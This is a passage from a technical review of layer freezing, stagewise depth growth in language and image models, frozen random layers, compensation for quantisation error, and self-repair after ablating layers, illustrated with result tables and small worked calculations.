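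LayerLock avoids collapse by freezing the layers that produce the targets. The network starts by predicting pixels. The trainer then freezes the first layer and switches the target to that layer's output, h₁, then freezes the second layer and uses h₂, and so on. When the target is hₖ, the network minimises the average of (ĥₖ − hₖ)², where ĥₖ is its prediction. Because the weights that produce hₖ are frozen, the network can't lower the loss by making the target trivial. The first layer has already learned from pixels, so its output carries information about the video. By contrast, in Moon and colleagues' language-model experiment, a block that predicted its own activations could alter them to make the task easier.

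In LayerLock, Erdogan and colleagues trained one large model on pixels for 160,000 of about 488,000 steps, then froze one layer every 10,000 steps until 32 were frozen. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights without collapse and improved results on recognising actions and estimating depth. LayerLock changes the training targets as well as freezing layers, so the improvement cannot be credited to freezing alone.

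*LayerLock* also applies its method to V-JEPA, a model that already used a moving-average teacher. According to the paper's supplement, freezing made the teacher unnecessary for preventing collapse, but it was kept because it gave better results. *Rethinking JEPA* describes a simpler scheme, which trains a teacher to reconstruct pixels, freezes all of it, and then trains a second network to predict the teacher's activations.

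### Freezing from the top down

Two studies reversed the usual order of freezing and got better results than ordinary training. *Train your classifier first* (2021) starts with a fully trained network, freezes its top layer, resets the layers below to random weights and retrains them. It then freezes the next layer down as well and repeats the process until the error on held-out data rises.

The main test was speech recognition on recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. In three networks with different random starting weights, the share of wrong characters fell from 9.7% to 8.2%, from 10.4% to 8.5% and from 10.2% to 8.9%. When the researchers instead froze the lowest layer of the first network and retrained the layers above, the error rose from 9.7% to 10.5%. On recorded telephone calls, freezing only the output layers lowered the share of wrong words from 9.0% to 8.6%.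 A small language model improved slightly.

The proposed explanation is that the top layers start to overfit while the lower ones can still improve. To test this, the researchers took the top layers from different stages of a training run, froze them, and trained new lower layers beneath them on unseen recordings. The best top layers came from the eleventh pass through the data, around when the original network's held-out error was lowest. Top layers from later passes gave worse results. Freezing can therefore act as early stopping for part of a network. The method takes a lot of computation, though, because every newly frozen layer requires another training run.

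The second study concerns continued pretraining, which means training an existing language model on more text. In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first looked at where Qwen3 models form their answers to simple word-pair tasks. The probability of the final answer changed most in the deep layers, while erasing the examples in the prompt had a more variable effect in the shallow layers. Wu and colleagues concluded that developers should freeze the deep half and train the shallow half.

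The test used 262 billion tokens of Chinese text and a model with 0.6 billion weights. The scores come from two multiple-choice exams in Chinese, with answers read from the model's output probabilities.

| Layers trained | C-Eval | CMMLU | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 25.3% | 141 hours |
| Deep half only | 25.6% | 25.6% | 112 hours |
| Shallow half only | 29.6% | 28.4% | 107 hours |

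Training only the shallow half gave the best scores, but this is weak evidence for a general rule. The exams offer four options per question, and two of the three models scored little better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Even the best model completed a sentence contrasting Washington with New York by calling New York the capital of the United States. The main results also omit the original model's scores, so it is unclear whether the best model improved on the original or just got worse by less than the others. Wu and colleagues evaluated each model five times but report only one training run per strategy.

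Both studies started with already trained networks and froze the top layers to protect what those layers had learned, much as some researchers freeze layers to preserve safety training. Their results are therefore consistent with the finding that lower layers settle first in a network trained from scratch.

### What makes a freeze harmless?

The safest time to freeze depends on how much the network has already learned. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* applied FreezeOut's method both to fine-tuning and to training from scratch:

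| Network and data | Starting weights | Accuracy without freezing | Accuracy with freezing | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | Pretrained | 93.07% | 92.91% | 38% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Pretrained | 82.60% | 82.35% | 33% |
| DeiT (a transformer), CIFAR-100 | Pretrained | 89.00% | 88.62% | 33% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | Random | 74.62% | 73.76% | 19% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | Random | 64.89% | 64.08% | 28% |

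Freezing lowered the pretrained networks' scores by at most 0.4 points and the others' by at least 0.8, even though it saved more computation in the pretrained networks. The data sets differ, so starting weights may not explain the whole difference. But the lower layers of a pretrained network have already been trained together with a complete set of upper layers, so they should need less further training.

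When training starts from random weights, MosaicML recommends leaving every layer trainable for at least the first 10% of training. The Egeria results suggest that a planned drop in the learning rate is a reason to wait longer before freezing layers or to unfreeze those already frozen. Lower layers can usually freeze first, but skip connections produce exceptions, and the order can reverse when the upper layers hold something worth protecting.

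A layer that has settled while training on one data set may still need to change for another. All the rules above detect a settled layer from the current training data, so they can't predict what a later task will require. *Efficient Self-supervised Continual Learning with Progressive Task-correlated Layer Freezing* (2023) studies networks that learn a series of tasks, and argues that the choice of layers to freeze must depend on how closely the tasks are related.

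## What happens when a network is grown in stages and nothing is frozen?

Some developers of large language models now use stagewise growth, a form of layer-by-layer building. Unlike greedy training, it uses the final loss at every stage and lets the old layers keep learning, so backward feature correction can still happen. In most experiments, growth has saved computation with little or no drop in quality. Grown networks can also work differently internally from ordinary ones, even when both predict text equally well.

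### One growth step

Cascade-correlation also enlarged a network during training, but it froze each unit it added. The current line of work began in 2019, when Linyuan Gong and colleagues introduced progressive stacking for BERT, an early transformer language model. They trained a shallow model, stacked copies of its layers to make a deeper one, and continued training. *A Survey of Resource-efficient LLM and Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that this performed similarly to training the large model from scratch, with less computation. *Efficient Stagewise Pretraining via Progressive Subnetworks* (2024) describes how each step can double the depth, for example from 3 layers to 6 to 12.

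A typical growth step today works like this:

1. Train the current network, say with eight layers, for a set number of steps.
2. Copy some of its layers. Copy the optimiser's state for them too, meaning the running averages of past gradients that it uses to choose the size and direction of each update.
3. Insert the copies into the network.
4. Continue training all the layers on the same loss.

A copy starts identical to its source. Because it sits at a different depth, it receives different inputs and a different error signal, so their weights diverge during training. The main choice is which layers to copy and where to put them. The table shows the options for an eight-layer network, with each layer numbered by its source.

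| Method | Layers copied | Order afterwards, from input to output |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking the whole network | 1–8 | 1–8, 1–8 |
| Interposition | 1–8 | 1, 1, 2, 2, …, 8, 8 |
| Gradual stacking, four at a time | 5–8 | 1–8, 5–8 |
| MIDAS, four at a time | 1–4 | 1–4, 1–4, 5–8 |
| LIDAS, four at a time | 3–6 | 1–6, 3–6, 7–8 |

*On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) introduced MIDAS, which divides the network into blocks and duplicates the middle one. The idea was that the first and last layers have special roles, so the copies should go between them. If the number of blocks is even, MIDAS duplicates the lower of the two central blocks. LIDAS instead copies the central layers, even if they belong to different blocks.

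Some schedules mix these options. To build a 32-layer model, *UpLoop* (2026) would stack two copies of an 8-layer model to get 16 layers. It would then put three copies of the middle eight layers between the bottom four and the top four.

These choices seem to matter little for the final loss. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (Bu, 2025) found almost no difference between stacking and interposition, though copying only the last layer was worse. Losses were also similar whether the optimiser's state was copied to the new layers, left blank for them or reset everywhere. Inserting copies usually makes the loss jump, because they change the network's output. Setting the last part of each copy to zero prevented the jump without slowing later learning, but setting whole layers to zero left them unable to learn.

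### How much computation does growth save?

Growing a network saves computation because the network is shallow in the early stages. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, grew a language model with 1.7 billion weights from 4 layers to 24, four at a time. Each stage's length was proportional to its depth. The six stages took 170,000 steps in total, from about 8,100 at four layers to about 48,600 at 24, and training then continued for another 30,000 steps at full depth. Growth used about 22% fewer arithmetic operations than training all 24 layers throughout. The paper describes this as a 29% speedup because the ordinary model needed 1.29 times as many operations, but neither figure measures training time.

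The largest recent example is the model described in *InfiX-V1*, from November 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. It has 209 billion weights, of which about 14 billion are active for any one token. InfiX AI grew it in four steps during training:

1. Use more experts per token.
2. Add layers by stacking.
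3. Add experts by copying the busiest ones, with some noise.
4. Use more experts per token again.

Only the second step increased the depth. The loss jumped when the new layers were added, then fell below its earlier level within 100 steps. It recovered much more slowly after the new experts were added.

To measure the benefit of adding layers, InfiX AI ran separate experiments on small models and fitted a curve to the losses. If C is the total training computation, the loss L is

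L = 2.426 × C^(−0.0597) for ordinary training

L = 2.394 × C^(−0.0597) for training with one depth growth

The coefficients differ by only 1.3%, but loss falls slowly as computation rises, so even a small difference in loss is expensive to make up. Setting the two losses equal gives the ratio of computation needed:

(2.394 / 2.426)^(1 / 0.0597) ≈ 0.80

The grown models therefore reached the same loss with about 20% less computation. The comparison is fair because both kinds of model had the same final size, data and learning-rate schedule, and the total for the grown models included the computation spent before they grew.

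However, InfiX AI fitted the law to models that grew from 12 layers to 18 or from 16 to 24, ending with 1.4 and 3 billion weights. It also used the same exponent for both curves, which assumes that the percentage saved is the same at every scale. It did not train a 209-billion-weight model at full size from the start, so the saving at that scale is an extrapolation.

Bu took the idea much further, by starting with one transformer layer or none at all. A model with no layers has only the token embeddings and an output layer. After 80% of training, Bu expanded it to full depth in a single step. If the small model has N₁ weights and the large one N₂, the computation relative to ordinary training is about

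0.8 × (N₁ / N₂) + 0.2

For a 60-layer model with 7 billion weights and a starting model with 0.15 billion, this comes to about 22%. The final loss was within 0.2% of the ordinary model's.

The large model benefited from the training that came before the last fifth of the run. Bu trained a full-size model from scratch for only as long as that last fifth, with the same type of learning-rate schedule, and its loss was clearly higher. The effect of expanding late depended on the learning-rate schedule. When the rate stayed constant for most of training, grown models needed about the same amount of data to catch up whether they expanded early or late. When it declined steadily from the start, a GPT-2 model that expanded after the halfway point failed to catch up.

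Bu also concluded that one expansion is enough, because growing in several stages gave no better loss for the same amount of computation. But the most interesting effects of gradual growth do not show up in the loss.

*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) doubled the depth of trained models and found that growth helped less when the original model had trained for longer, and less for larger models. With enough further training, starting from scratch was more efficient. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) found more favourable results with mixture-of-experts models that were grown after they had finished training. They matched or slightly outperformed models trained from scratch with the same total compute. The paper also reports a larger gain, a 10.6% improvement in accuracy, but that comparison leaves out the compute used to train the original small model.

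### Reasoning and knowledge

Kapl and colleagues trained the ordinary, MIDAS and LIDAS models on the same text. The table shows results for the models with 1.7 billion weights.

| Measure | Ordinary | MIDAS | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on new text (lower is better) | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Questions answered from memory | 18.6% | 18.5% | 19.1% |
| Questions about a supplied passage | 29.6% | 28.8% | 29.8% |
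| Maths word problems | 13.8% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Simple reasoning tasks | 34.8% | 40.9% | 47.3% |

The loss was practically the same, but the grown models did better at maths word problems and simple reasoning tasks. The reasoning tasks, which involve continuing a repeated list of random words or looking up a variable's value in a list, mostly test whether the model can find and use information in the prompt. The maths advantage was less stable. After extra training on mathematical web pages, LIDAS's lead over the ordinary model shrank from 4.8 points to 1.3, but in a smaller model with 360 million weights, the same training increased the lead.

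Other researchers got worse results from growth alone. In *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining*, Singh, Band and Adeli (2026) suspected that a growing model also needs text that gets harder, and they compared methods at equal computation. They sorted web pages into high-school, undergraduate and graduate levels, then gave the model harder text as it grew from 8 layers to 16. The table shows results for models with about a billion weights. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

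| Method | Average accuracy on five tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full depth, mixed text | 37.4% | 20.8 |
| Full depth, easier text first | 37.3% | 21.9 |
| Growth with new random layers, mixed text | 34.2% | 29.5 |
| MIDAS, mixed text | 33.6% | 27.6 |
| Growth with random layers, easier text first | 39.1% | 25.3 |

Neither the curriculum nor growth helped by itself at this scale, but together they gave the highest accuracy. The combined method still had worse perplexity than ordinary training, so it did better only on the tests. It also freezes the old layers for about the first fifth of each stage, while the new, randomly initialized ones learn, before all the layers train together.

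With a budget equal to 20 billion tokens at full depth, accuracy was 38.4% for ordinary training, 39.7% with the curriculum, and 42.3% with both the curriculum and growth. About a third of the total improvement came from the order of the text. The ordinary model's perplexity was 26.3, worse than in the experiment with an eighth of the budget, so it is a doubtful baseline.

MIDAS may have done so badly here because training was short. Singh and colleagues' main comparison used a budget equal to 2.5 billion tokens, whereas Kapl and colleagues trained a model of similar size on about 400 billion. Layers added late in a short run have little time to become useful.

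Singh and colleagues also point out that, in the original MIDAS experiments, grown models lagged on questions they had to answer from memory. This weakness had almost disappeared in Kapl and colleagues' larger models. A controlled experiment suggests why it might occur. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight labelled examples and then a character to label. The labels never changed during training, so a network could either match the character to an example or memorise its label.

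Separate tests of the two abilities showed that a network grown from 4 layers to 12 was better than an ordinary 12-layer network at using the examples, but worse at recalling memorised labels. On both tests it resembled an ordinary 4-layer network, which is how it started. The later layers gave it the capacity to memorise more, but by then it already had another way to solve the task.

### Same loss, different computation

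In an ordinary language model, the later layers often contribute little. Kapl and colleagues tested this in their 2025 models by training a small adapter for each layer that turned the layer's output into a prediction, as if the network ended there. On a variable-lookup task, the ordinary 24-layer model reached its final accuracy by about layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept improving until the last layer. Skipping late layers also harmed the grown models more than ordinary ones.

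They then rearranged layers in the finished models. Swapping two neighbouring blocks of four layers quickly damaged the ordinary model, while MIDAS lost relatively little. Swapping blocks of eight in the middle reduced the ordinary model to chance, but not the grown ones. The order within a block still mattered, since reversing four consecutive layers hurt the grown models much more than swapping blocks did, especially where the reversal crossed a boundary between blocks.

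This fits another pattern in the grown models. In the middle of these models, the contribution of attention, the part of a transformer layer that brings in information from other tokens, rose from the first to the fourth layer of each block, then dropped and rose again in the next. The third layer of each block drew on the output of almost all the layers before it. The ordinary model had no such cycle. Two models with the same architecture, training text and loss can therefore distribute computation differently across their layers because of how they were built.

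The later study traced where part of this structure came from. Each layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever followed it, which helps the model continue repeated patterns. In a 36-layer LIDAS model, the twelve strongest induction heads all descended from four heads in the original four-layer network. Two of those four were already strong before the first growth step, and ten of the twelve descended from them.

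The grown model also relied more on its induction heads than the ordinary model did. When Kapl and colleagues replaced the outputs of many induction heads with their average values, the grown model lost more of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. The mechanism had formed early, spread through the network by copying, and stayed in use even though training could change every copy.

It is not clear that gradual growth itself is the cause. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared grown models with looped ones, which pass their activations through the same block of layers several times. Looped models have their full depth from the start of training, yet they showed the same reliance on later layers and the same four-layer cycle. This suggests that repeating layers matters more than adding them late. The two kinds of model are similar enough that grown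 models can benefit from looping without being trained for it. Running a grown model's middle block one extra time up to doubled its accuracy on some reasoning tasks. Why models with repeated layers reason better than other models with the same loss is still an open question, according to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025).

These patterns can last in image networks. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues grew masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, and versions of DINOv3, which learn by matching the outputs of a slowly changing copy of themselves. Growth saved 14% to 25% of the computation. In a 24-layer masked autoencoder, gradual stacking raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet from 60.3% to 63.6%, but MIDAS lowered it to 59.6%.

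The stacked autoencoder developed its own four-layer cycle. Attention was spread across the image in the first layer of each group and concentrated on small areas in the third. The researchers also trained a similar model for 500,000 steps, growing it only during the first 50,000. By the end, its lead over the ordinary network had shrunk to about 1.1 points and the copied weights had become less alike, but the cycle remained.

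However, the network's use of depth shifted in the opposite direction. Skipping early layers did more damage than in an ordinary image network, and skipping many of the later ones did less. In DINOv3, attention moved from local to global at an earlier depth, and no clear four-layer cycle developed. The trainer's choice of how many layers to copy and where to put them can have a lasting effect on how the layers are organised. But it does not guarantee any particular property, because the training task and later learning still determine what each layer does.

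## How far can later layers be trained to make up for a fixed earlier layer?

When the lower layers of a network are frozen, the layers above can use only what those layers output, but training can still change the later weights to offset a fault below or suit a new task. The later layers have more freedom during this training than in self-repair, where a trained network offsets a change without retraining. Its success depends on how much information gets through the fixed layers and on whether gradient descent can find weights that use that information.

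### Retraining the top of a finished network

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, set out to measure how general each layer's features are. They split the 1,000 ImageNet categories at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half, then built new networks as follows:

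1. Copy the first n layers of a trained network, with n anywhere from 1 to 7.
2. Give the remaining layers new random weights.
3. Train on B, either with the copied layers frozen or with every layer learning.

The original B network reached 62.5% accuracy. The table compares the new networks with it.

| Source of the copied layers | During retraining | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Network B | Frozen | Unchanged for n = 1 or 2, lowest for n = 4 or 5, nearly back to normal for n = 6 or 7 |
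| Network B | Learning | About the same for every n |
| Network A | Frozen | Almost unchanged for n = 1 or 2, slightly lower for n = 3, clearly lower for n = 4 to 7 |
| Network A | Learning | Higher, by 1.6 points on average |

The first row is the surprising one, because gradient descent failed to find upper weights as good as the ones Yosinski and colleagues had thrown away. The frozen layers came from a network trained on the same images for the same task, and the original upper layers had worked well with them, so the frozen layers passed on enough information.

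Yosinski and colleagues explain this by co-adaptation. During the original training, neighbouring layers in the middle of the network adjusted to each other in ways that the upper layers could not relearn alone. Relearning only one or two layers was simple enough to succeed. Training the copied layers as well removed the drop.

The control also helps explain the results for network A. Most of the lost accuracy came from broken co-adaptation when n was 3, 4 or 5, and from features too specific to A's categories when n was 6 or 7. Accuracy also fell more when the tasks were less similar. With seven frozen layers, it fell by about 8 points when the categories were split at random, but by about 25 when one half held man-made objects and the other natural ones. Each network took nine and a half days to train, so there were few runs for each value of n.

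In the speech-recognition experiments in *Train your classifier first*, too, retraining the layers above a frozen lowest layer raised the error, while retraining the layers below a frozen top lowered it. The researchers also froze top layers from networks trained on 5% to 80% of the recordings, then trained new lower layers on recordings not used to train those networks. The final error was lower when the top layers had been trained on more data. Top and bottom probably differ because new lower layers still receive the whole input and can learn to produce outputs that suit the fixed top, while new upper layers receive only what the fixed bottom passes on.

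These results also suggest that some of the accuracy lost in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with nine frozen layers may have come from the difficulty of training new layers on top of any frozen stack, rather than from the lack of backward correction.

### Layers that never learned anything

Some networks work well even when the fixed layers have learned nothing. In *Reservoir Transformers*, Shen, Baevski and colleagues (2020) gave some transformer layers random weights that they never updated, and alternated these layers with ordinary ones in the middle of the network. The name comes from reservoir computing, an older method that trains a small output network on top of a fixed random one.

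The main tests were in translation. The table gives BLEU scores on validation data, averaged over three runs. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The encoder is the part of the model that processes the source sentence.

| Translation task | Encoder layers | All trained | Some random and frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 6 | 34.52 | 34.37 (2 random) |
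| German to English | 8 | 34.59 | 34.80 (2 random) |
| German to English | 12 | 34.29 | 34.78 (2 random) |
| English to German | 12 | 24.46 | 24.26 (4 random) |
| English to German | 24 | 24.69 | 25.11 (4 random) |
| English to German | 32 | 24.83 | 24.66 (4 random) |

Most of the differences are small. The most useful comparison is between networks with the same number of trained layers. On the German-to-English task, an encoder with six trained layers and two random ones scored 34.80, while one with six trained layers and no random ones scored 34.52, so the random layers seem to have helped a little.

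Random layers without attention did about as well as complete random transformer layers, and often saved more time. In the 24-layer English-to-German model, they cut the time to reach the best score from 17.6 hours to 12.6. Shen and colleagues concluded that a network should learn any attention it has, but that a random transformation afterwards can be useful. Placing several random layers in a row brought diminishing returns.

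They also trained a 12-layer language model with random weights in layers 3, 5, 7 and 9, and probed its representations. A probe for verb tense was right 86.8% of the time after the random fifth layer, compared with 80.2% after the fifth layer of an ordinary model. The random layer's input came from trained layers, which could adapt to it because the error signal still passed back through it. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the random layer had learned about tense. The layers below it were compensating, as well as those above.

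In a more extreme example, *Frozen in Time* (2025) describes a transformer for time-series forecasting whose encoder layers can all stay random and frozen. With only the final prediction head trained, it could match the fully trained version, and it did slightly better on two datasets. This result may also mean that these forecasting tasks need few learned features.

Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, froze a language model's first layer, the token embeddings, so only later layers could compensate. Training normally gives similar embeddings to tokens with related meanings. Bochkov instead drew each token as a small black-and-white image, compressed the image into a list of numbers, and used that list as the token's fixed embedding. Tokens of similar length ended up with similar embeddings, regardless of meaning.

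The largest models had 0.5 billion weights, and the loss fell almost identically with frozen and trainable embeddings. When Bochkov replaced the character images with random noise, a smaller model still learned, but five to ten times more slowly.

Bochkov also reports a large advantage for frozen embeddings on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The model with frozen embeddings scored 22.3% and the one with trainable embeddings scored 11.4%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing, so they are not evidence that freezing the embeddings improves reasoning. The loss curves do show that later layers can learn to model text when the embeddings carry no information about meaning.

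### Why random layers can be tolerable

A fixed layer can scramble its input without losing any of it. In the small network from the first section, the hidden activations were 2 and 1, and output weights of 2 and −1 turned them into an output of 3. Suppose a fixed random layer now rotates the two activations before they reach the output:

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

−0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = −1

With the old output weights, the network would now give 5. Changing them to 0.4 and −2.2 gives 0.4 × 2 + (−2.2) × (−1) = 3 again, and also restores the old output for every other pair of activations. The next layer can compensate for any rotation in the same way. A rotation matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is the transpose of Q and I is the identity matrix. If the next layer used weights W on activations h, it can use WQᵀ on the rotated activations Qh, because WQᵀQh = Wh.

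Shen and colleagues chose random matrices of this kind for their frozen layers because such matrices should preserve as much information as possible. A layer's nonlinear function can still destroy some of that information. If a ReLU followed the rotation above, it would turn the −1 into 0. But if a second unit computed the same sum with the opposite sign, the next layer could recover the −1, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. A wide random layer tends to lose less because it has many units whose weights point in different directions.

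Skip connections also help preserve the signal that enters a frozen layer. In the reservoir transformers, the next layer receives x + R(x), where R is the frozen layer's random transformation, so the original signal x is still present unless R(x) cancels part of it.

Random layers did much worse in Yosinski and colleagues' network, which had no skip connections. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers at the bottom and was close to chance with three or more. However, training did not converge with three random layers, and they thought different settings might have given much better results. An earlier study had found that random filters worked almost as well as learned ones in smaller networks. The low accuracy may therefore have been partly due to training problems rather than to information lost in the random layers.

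Bochkov's random-noise embeddings also separate these two problems. The later layers still received the token's identity, so they could learn the task, but the form it came in made learning much slower.

### Fitting a layer around rounding errors

In quantisation, the best compensation has an exact formula. Developers quantise a model to save memory, storing its weights with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so each weight has to move to one of them. Developers often do this after training, one layer at a time, using a few sample texts called calibration data. *OneComp* (2026), which describes a toolkit for compressing models, calls the spread of errors from layer to layer the central challenge of this approach.

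Errors from an early layer can grow as they pass through later ones. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives a bound for networks with skip connections, in which each later block can multiply an error by up to 1 + K. K is the largest factor by which the block, excluding its skip connection, can stretch the difference between two inputs. If K were 0.1 in each of 30 later blocks, an early error could grow to as much as about 17 times its original size.

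Let X be the activations that a layer received in the original network, with one row per unit and one column per calibration token. Let X′ be what it receives now that the developer has rounded the layers below. The layer's original weights are W, and the developer has to choose new weights W′. There are two possible goals:

- Reproduce what the old weights would do with the altered input, by minimising ‖WX′ − W′X′‖².
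- Reproduce what the layer did in the original network, by minimising ‖WX − W′X′‖².

If W′ could take any value, the first goal would be met perfectly by W′ = W. The layer would then do nothing about the errors from below. The second goal makes the layer compensate for them. Its solution is

W* = WXX′ᵀ(X′X′ᵀ)⁻¹

This is ordinary least squares. With these weights, the remaining error WX − W*X′ has no linear relationship with any of the incoming activations, so no change to the weights can reduce it. The formula requires X′X′ᵀ to be invertible. The developer then rounds W* to the grid.

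With single numbers, the calculation is simple. Suppose one layer multiplies its input x by 1.3 and the next multiplies by 2, for an output of 2.6x. If the developer rounds the first gain to 1, then X = 1.3x and X′ = x, and the formula gives

W* = (2 × 1.3x × x) / x² = 2.6

Raising the second gain from 2 to 2.6 repairs the error exactly. If the second gain must also be a whole number, the best choice is 3. The network then outputs 3x, which is closer to the target of 2.6x than the 2x it would give without compensation.

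If the developer instead rounds the first gain to 0, the second layer receives 0 for every input. The formula would require dividing by zero, and no gain can recover x.

### How much does compensation recover?

*GPTAQ* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied the second goal to large language models. It extends GPTQ, a widely used method designed for the first goal. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to offset each new error. GPTAQ adds a second adjustment for errors from earlier layers.

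The table shows the perplexity of several of Meta's Llama models on Wikipedia text, with activations rounded to four bits. In all the rounded versions, a rotation first spreads out unusually large values, so rounding does less harm.

| Model | Weights | Original | Simple rounding | GPTQ | GPTAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 4-bit | 5.47 | 7.98 | 6.00 | 5.86 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 4-bit | 3.32 | 4.03 | 3.71 | 3.69 |
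| Llama 3, 8B | 4-bit | 6.14 | 9.91 | 7.80 | 7.37 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 4-bit | 2.85 | 46.6 | 9.44 | 6.93 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 2-bit | 5.47 | 7,700 | 32.6 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 2-bit | 2.85 | 39,000 | 444 | 39.1 |

Compensating for inherited errors helped in every case, and it helped most where rounding had done the most damage. But it never restored the original model's performance. Even with GPTAQ, the 4-bit version of Llama 3 70B had more than twice the original perplexity.

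Li and colleagues also tested the two adjustments separately on the 8B model. Offsetting only the current layer's rounding errors lowered perplexity from 9.91 to 7.80, and offsetting only inherited errors lowered it to 7.97. Using both lowered it to about 7.4. Much of the added gain from using both depended on rounding the activations before correcting the weights, so the correction covered both sources of error. With the order reversed, GPTAQ scored 7.68, only slightly better than GPTQ.

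*LoaQ* (2025) points out that GPTAQ and similar methods, which correct each layer's output, let errors build up along the skip connections of a residual network. If the residual stream should carry x but carries x + e, a layer that perfectly reproduces its original output F(x) leaves the stream carrying x + e + F(x), so the error e remains. The layer would have to output F(x) − e to remove it.

### When repairing one layer harms the whole

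A correction that brings one layer closer to its original output can still make the final output worse. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, gives an example with three gains of 1.4, 2 and 0.72, each of which must become a whole number from 0 to 3. For an input of 1, the original output is 2.016.

| Method | First gain | Second gain | Third gain | Output | Error |
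|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding each gain separately | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.016 |
| Compensating at each layer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.984 |

After the first gain falls from 1.4 to 1, the best second gain is 2.8, which rounds to 3. This brings the second layer's output closer to its original value. But the third gain would then need to be 0.672, and the nearest allowed value is 1. Without compensation, the rounding errors happen to cancel almost exactly. If the third gain had been 1.1 instead of 0.72, compensation would have reduced the error from 1.08 to 0.08.

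This matters for Quantization Error Propagation (QEP), a 2025 method by Yamato Arai and Yuma Ichikawa that moves the weights part or all of the way from W to W* before rounding. Its published theory guaranteed that compensation would never increase a bound on the network's output error. Guo disproves this with a two-layer example in which rounding errors of opposite sign cancel, but compensation removes one and leaves the other.

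Guo also proves that, in a network without nonlinear functions, compensation does not increase the average squared error if the rounding errors are random, average zero and meet some further conditions. Even this weaker guarantee can fail with ReLU. The same weights apply to every calibration example, so a correction can reduce a unit's error on examples where the unit is off and the error doesn't affect the output, but increase it on examples where the unit is on.

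Compensation can still help despite these counterexamples. In Guo's experiments on two language models with 8 billion weights, rounded to four bits, moving halfway to W* beat uncompensated rounding on every text tested. However, choosing the amount of compensation to lower the whole network's loss on the calibration data did not reliably lower its loss on new text.

### What later layers cannot restore

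For any choice of new weights W′, the error in a layer's output splits into two parts, as Guo notes:

‖WX − W′X′‖² = ‖WX − W*X′‖² + ‖(W* − W′)X′‖²

The first part is whatever in the original output no weighted sum of the incoming activations can reproduce, so it is the same whatever weights the developer chooses. The second part comes from using weights other than the ideal W*, and finer rounding can shrink it.

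Suppose a layer adds two activations, u and v, and a change to an earlier layer sets v to zero. If v was always exactly half of u, the layer can multiply u by 1.5 and lose nothing. If v was half of u plus some independent variation, multiplying by 1.5 recovers only the part of v that u predicts, and the variation is lost. The repair also depends on the relationship between u and v in the calibration data, so it will give the wrong answer on inputs where v would not have been about half of u.

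This limit applies to a single linear layer. A deeper or nonlinear set of later layers may recover more, but only from information that still reaches it, as in the three-bit example.

Later layers can therefore re-code the information that reaches them, but they cannot restore information that was removed earlier. A fixed layer that only rearranges its input barely restricts what the layers above can compute, though it may make their weights harder to find. It imposes a firm limit only if it removes information and no skip connection or related unit carries that information past it.

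## Do trained networks undo changes made to a single layer?

Later layers can offset a change to an earlier layer even when their own weights stay fixed. If a researcher alters one layer's output while a trained network is processing an input, the later layers receive different activations, and their new outputs can cancel part of the change. This self-repair is common in language models, but it is usually partial and varies a lot between inputs.

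### Direct and total effects

Researchers often ablate a component to find out what it does. They replace its output during a run with zeros, an average, or its output on an unrelated text, then measure how the prediction changes. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and so adds some amount to the logit of the correct token. This amount is the component's direct effect. The logit would fall by that much if the component disappeared and every other component's output stayed the same. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the logit when later components can respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

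self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later computation makes up for 60% of the removed contribution.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues gave 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, to a language model with 7 billion weights. They replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers also lost an input they may have needed.

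The later layers responded in two ways. First, when the researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18, for example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Second, some late MLPs (the parts of transformer layers that process each token separately) normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

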